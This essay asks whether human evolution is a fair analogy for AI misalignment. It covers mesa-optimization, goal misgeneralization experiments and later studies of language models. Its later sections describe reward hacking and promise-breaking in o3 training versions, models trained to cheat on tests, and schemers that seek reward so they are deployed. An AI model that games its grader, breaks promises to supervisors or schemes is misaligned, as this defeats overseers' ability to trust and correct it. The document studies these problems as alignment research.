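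The writer Kaj Sotala thinks contraception is a poor example of people abandoning what selection gave them, because people limited their families long before modern methods existed. He quotes anthropological reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide during one period of fieldwork. Foragers have to carry small children between camps, and they tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put them to work. Sotala infers that humans evolved several desires, including for sex, for children and for looking after children, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. He thinks modern people are weighing the same desires in a new setting, and cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had nor wanted children.

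This is persuasive about the desires, but it doesn't show that the weighing still serves fitness. A forager who can carry only one small child may have more surviving children by spacing births widely. Rich parents with supermarkets and hospitals don't face that limit. One commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that people with the most freedom to choose how many children they have tend to have fewer. That looks like a departure from fitness, although only a count of grandchildren and later descendants could confirm it.

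Sotala also objects to the idea that evolution was ever optimizing for fitness. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour, starting with 100 moths in which 60% of the gene copies are the variant for lightness and the rest are the variant for darkness. He lets all the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light variant is fitter, but Sotala was selecting for lightness, and fitness only measured how strongly he selected for it. If he had bred for darkness, dark moths would have been fitter by definition.

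Sotala argues that natural selection also has no constant target called fitness, and that it can favour one trait and then its opposite. When soot from factories blackened English cities, dark moths spread because birds had more trouble seeing them. When the air cleared, light moths took over again.

Leo Gao replied that a breeder's choice of colour determines fitness, but in the wild nobody chooses a colour, and whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce becomes more common. Survival and reproduction therefore explain both changes of direction, while "selection for lightness" explains only one. Gao agreed that calling fitness evolution's objective is sloppy shorthand, but thought the divergence remained because people have the same drives as their ancestors, and those drives now lead to fewer children.

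Sotala accepted most of this. He agreed that a behaviour can continue after it stops serving the function it evolved for, and rejected only the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognizably different from what selection favoured. Gao answered that broad drives can produce very new behaviour. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. The two mainly disagreed about how far behaviour has moved, and Yudkowsky's 2007 argument needs only the weaker claim, which Sotala accepted.

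Cannell judges evolution by the number of copies of human genes, not by human motives, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence regularly turned animals away from reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of clever species that died out, and we don't. He considers human evolution a success story, and both he and Sotala were disputing its use as a warning about AI.

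A commenter objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals. If a gene helps its bearers have slightly more young than others of their species, but each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction, the gene will spread through the whole species even if this makes the species shrink or die out. Someone else replied that measuring success by relative frequency would count a gene as a winner for cutting a population from a million to ten, as long as all ten carried it. Cannell answered that such a gene could fail in the long run by being too successful. He thinks selection also acts on groups and species, which would favour defences against such genes.

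Selection between groups does happen, but the standard view in biology, which Cannell was given in reply, is that selection within a species is usually far stronger. If that's right, population size is weak evidence of whether people do what selection favours. If every variant in a population doubles, none has gained on its rivals. Between 1990 and 2024, the world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8.2 billion while the average number of children per woman fell by one. Cannell's numbers are evidence against the idea that a gap between human desires and fitness must quickly lead to extinction, but the gap can exist without causing extinction.

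Selection may also bring what people want closer to what it rewards. Another commenter under Cannell's post expected groups that have more children to replace those that have fewer, until people enjoy having children more than sex. Someone else doubted this because culture changes much faster than genes and has so far lowered birth rates in one developing country after another.

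## Mesa-optimization and experiments on trained AI systems

Nearly four years before Yudkowsky's 2007 post, the computer engineer Wei Dai used low birth rates in rich countries as a warning about AI. On 31 December 2003, he wrote to SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, to ask why people are not faithful servants of their genes. He argued that reproduction had depended on fixed desires that genes gave people, which birth control bypasses, and on religion and other traditional ideas that justified having children. Those defences failed once printing and later technologies let new ideas spread quickly. Dai expected a superintelligent machine to bypass its built-in desires just as easily.

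Dai blamed competing ideas, whereas Yudkowsky's squirrel goes wrong without having any ideas. Dai's 2003 message also made the comparison with AI that Yudkowsky's 2007 post leaves out. Dai's message attracted little notice, and he later guessed that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had reinvented the idea around 2016.

Yudkowsky gave the idea a name at roughly that time. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a page on a website he helped to start, defines a "daemon" as an optimizer that arises because another process has optimized a system very hard. In this sense, humans are daemons of natural selection. Yudkowsky worried that an advanced AI could produce one by accident while improving its own parts. A short history in LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the page to "probably in 2016" and mentions Dai's message only as a similar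 idea.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to replace "daemon", which they thought made the thing sound too human. Their reference list includes the daemons page and a 2008 post by Yudkowsky about measuring optimization, but not "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism". The documented line of influence therefore starts with the daemons page. Yudkowsky may have carried the idea there from his 2007 posts, but neither the page nor the paper shows this.

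### Two levels and three

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through options for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of the network, so the training process is an optimizer, and its criterion is called the base objective. The trained network usually isn't an optimizer. If it does search, for example by comparing plans, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective.

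The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and it would score equally well either way until it met a blue door.

They used evolution to illustrate these terms. Natural selection is the base optimizer and fitness is the base objective. Plants run heuristics that selection has favoured, while humans search for ways to get what they want, so human brains are mesa-optimizers. In a footnote, the researchers call this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that mesa-optimizers can exist, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

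*Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* doesn't fit this scheme neatly, because it has three levels. Selection favours reproduction, the calorie signal rewards eating, and the squirrel learns which nuts to eat. The calorie signal isn't the base objective, since selection doesn't choose squirrels by how many calories they eat. It isn't quite a mesa-objective either, because the squirrel doesn't compare plans by how many calories each would bring. A squirrel that only repeats rewarded acts is more like a plant than like a person working out how to get chocolate, and by this definition only the person is a mesa-optimizer.

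The squirrel's learning is a harder case. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers, and in 2019 they thought networks trained to do their own reinforcement learning came closest to mesa-optimization. By that standard, the squirrel's brain might be optimizing for calories over many meals, even though it doesn't search through options when it picks up a nut. Either way, the squirrel would overeat if food became plentiful.

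The third level also affects which AI alignment problem the squirrel illustrates. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which means making the training criterion match what the programmers want, from inner alignment, which means making the mesa-objective match the training criterion. If AI training is like natural selection, a creature that wants calories and not offspring resembles a failure of inner alignment. If AI training is instead like the squirrel's own learning, the calorie signal corresponds to a reward that programmers wrote. The squirrel has then learned exactly what it was rewarded for, so the fault is in the reward, and the problem is one of outer alignment.

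### Is training like evolution or like a lifetime?

Quintin Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning over a human lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he objects to the common story that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. Each person starts learning from scratch at birth, from reward signals and errors in predicting what they will sense. Someone who loves ice cream, for example, has usually eaten it since childhood. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs on different data, and a difference between them doesn't show what happens when a trained system meets new conditions.

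Pope also points out that a brain, at a conservative two updates per second, makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. Death then erases what the brain learned, except for whatever culture preserves. No AI developer would train a system for billions of steps, make one small change to its starting design and delete everything it had learned.

This is a good objection to treating modern humans as a trained system in a new setting, but it doesn't apply to the calorie sensor, which selection shaped under old conditions and which now operates under new ones. The nearest equivalent in AI is a reward that developers design for certain tasks and then keep using for others. So the squirrel is still a reason to worry about badly chosen rewards, but a much weaker reason to think that a network will learn something other than what it is rewarded for.

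*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) also objects that evolution and AI training shape different things. Selection acts on genomes, and a genome probably can't specify a brain that will reliably want something as abstract as fitness in whatever environment it grows up in. AI training adjusts the network that acts. Evolution's failure would be a fair warning to developers who tried to control an AI's goals only by choosing its architecture and training settings, but nobody is trying to do that. The writer accepts only the weak conclusion that a process which selects by some criterion *can* produce something with other goals.

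A commenter under the post thought the main argument could be made without evolution. A low training error doesn't show how a network achieves it, so it doesn't show what the network will do outside training. Evolution is one example of this, and experiments on networks can provide better ones.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares drew a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception, and that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, quotes them as writing that a currently obedient AI might end up "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience". Hanson replies that the argument proves too much, because it would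 apply equally to any human descendants whose values changed. He also doubts that past training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later.

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts that evolution illustrates the basic point, that a system in new conditions won't automatically do what it was trained to do. But he thinks it is a poor guide to how hard alignment will be, because developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make systems that keep pursuing their intended goals in unfamiliar environments. They can shape an AI in finer detail than selection could, look at its internal workings, and test it in many settings, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also train against a desire for power, which selection often rewarded.

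Jeremy Gillen replied that MacAskill had left out most of the book's argument. On Gillen's reading, evolution and a series of AI examples support only one premise, that the relationship between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that the complications are hard to find and fix, and that some of them appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time or built other AIs. Someone objected that few readers would understand the book this way.

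If Gillen is right about the book, he and MacAskill agree about what evolution shows. They disagree about whether developers' tests will catch the complications, and the squirrel example provides no evidence about that.

### Agents that learned the wrong target

In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

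To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. The network had thus learned two different stand-ins for the coin, going right when choosing actions and touching the wall when estimating reward.

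This is good evidence that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting while its behaviour stops serving the reward, but weaker evidence about its goals. "Go right" describes what the agent did, but reflexes could produce the same movements without search or a representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Another of their experiments is closer to the 2007 post. Agents collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent even tried to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory. The researchers suggest that keys were an easier target because agents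 came across them more often than they opened chests. They cite Singh and colleagues' work on optimal rewards and compare the agents' interest in keys to people's interest in food.

Unlike a squirrel, which keeps learning, these agents had stopped learning before the test. The experiments show a gap between reward and learned behaviour, which a squirrel can close by continuing to learn. It can't close the gap Yudkowsky described, which is between reward and what selection favours.

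More varied training also helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents far more likely to go for it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents could find coins anywhere in a level if coins had appeared throughout the last fifth of each training level. This supports MacAskill's optimism about testing and training in many settings. But the researchers had created the problem themselves, so they knew to vary the coin's position.

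Brown and Young (2026) studied multi-stage training in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. Twelve agents had one target, and 96 learned a second after the first. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

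The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate them. Agents also kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second, even when the second target lacked those features. When the two targets shared a feature, that feature became more important to the agents, and they learned less about the second target's new features. The order of the training stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

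A consistent ranking is better evidence of something like a goal than a tendency to run right is, but it doesn't show that an agent compares plans. The persistence of early targets resembles Yudkowsky's explanation in *Thou Art Godshatter* for why human rewards outlasted the arrival of planning, which is that the later process built on what was already there. Brown and Young also found a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, even for kinds of training not used to fit the model. The link between training and preferences is therefore complicated but predictable, at least for small agents in mazes, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested that for AI it might not be predictable even in principle.

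### Language models that follow their grader

A squirrel can't try to fool its calorie sensor, because it doesn't know it has one. But a language model has usually read about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it could learn to aim for a high score from its automated grader rather than success at the task.

This is hard to detect, since a model that aims to please the grader and a model that wants to do the task well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Telling a model in a prompt what the grader likes doesn't help much either, because the model may recognize a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed instead. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy,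 the documents described a grader that rewarded one way of writing code and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write code in a given style:

gap = rate(grader prefers it, users don't) − rate(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The grader's and users' preferences have to conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the gaps correctly identified which model had been trained to please whom.

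They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025, that had been saved at different points during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its work without that tool. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
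|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Later version** | 87% | 9% |

The gap in favour of the grader grew from 16 points to 78. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap also tended to grow over training on 14 coding tests, while comparisons that left the grader out changed relatively little.

Training a model to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a second model trained to cheat. Cheating is still different from reward-seeking, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A model might skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing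 the grader at all.

These results are better evidence about goals than CoinRun is, because the task stayed the same and only the model's beliefs changed. Højmark and colleagues could therefore show that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does. They also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model may care about its grader in coding tasks and not elsewhere, and the o3 versions studied were not the ones OpenAI released.

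Reinforcement learning produced nearly opposite failures in the CoinRun agent and the later o3 version. The CoinRun agent kept running to the right after the reward had moved, whereas o3 changed its behaviour to match whatever it predicted the grader would reward.

### One reward, several motivations

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) suggest why the same kind of training can have such different results. They treat an AI as a collection of patterns that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to highly rewarded behaviour. Like natural selection, it acts on a motivation only through the behaviour that motivation produces.

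They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. At least three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum:

- A **reward-seeker** wants the reward itself. Mallen and Shlegeris place it in a broader group of "fitness-seekers", which want to be selected or want something that closely causes selection.
- A **schemer** wants something else in the long run, such as power or paperclips, and seeks high reward so that developers will keep it and deploy it.
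- A **kludge** has many narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, which together produce the best behaviour in training.

A kludge can contain motivations that operate only in some settings. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model, studied by Anthropic researchers, that was motivated to exploit its reward in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

The motivation that developers intended may not be on this list. If some tests are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code will score lower than one that also wants to pass the wrong tests. Intended motivations can still survive, because training rarely pushes a model to the maximum score. Many models never find a way to cheat that raises their score, so training has no cheating to reinforce.

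The resulting motivation must therefore depend on something besides reward. Mallen and Shlegeris list several candidates, which favour different motivations. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to store than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over kludges. Many possible long-term goals would make an AI scheme, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that reward serves its goal, and training may favour quicker routes to the same action. What the model learned from text before reinforcement learning matters too. The account leaves out what an AI might decide by reflecting on its own motivations, which could matter more than any of these.

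Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey also evolved different likes under the same rules, but the researchers could read the rewards directly. Nobody can yet reliably read a large language model's motivations this way, so researchers have to find situations in which different motivations lead to different actions.

The promise-breaking test is one such situation, and its result counts against the idea that the later version of o3 was simply following its developers' wishes. It doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, since both would do what they believed the grader rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that might distinguish them, in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful and the AI knows that accepting will lead them to retrain it. A reward-seeker should accept, but an AI that wants to keep its influence should refuse, and so would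 an AI that didn't want to do harm.
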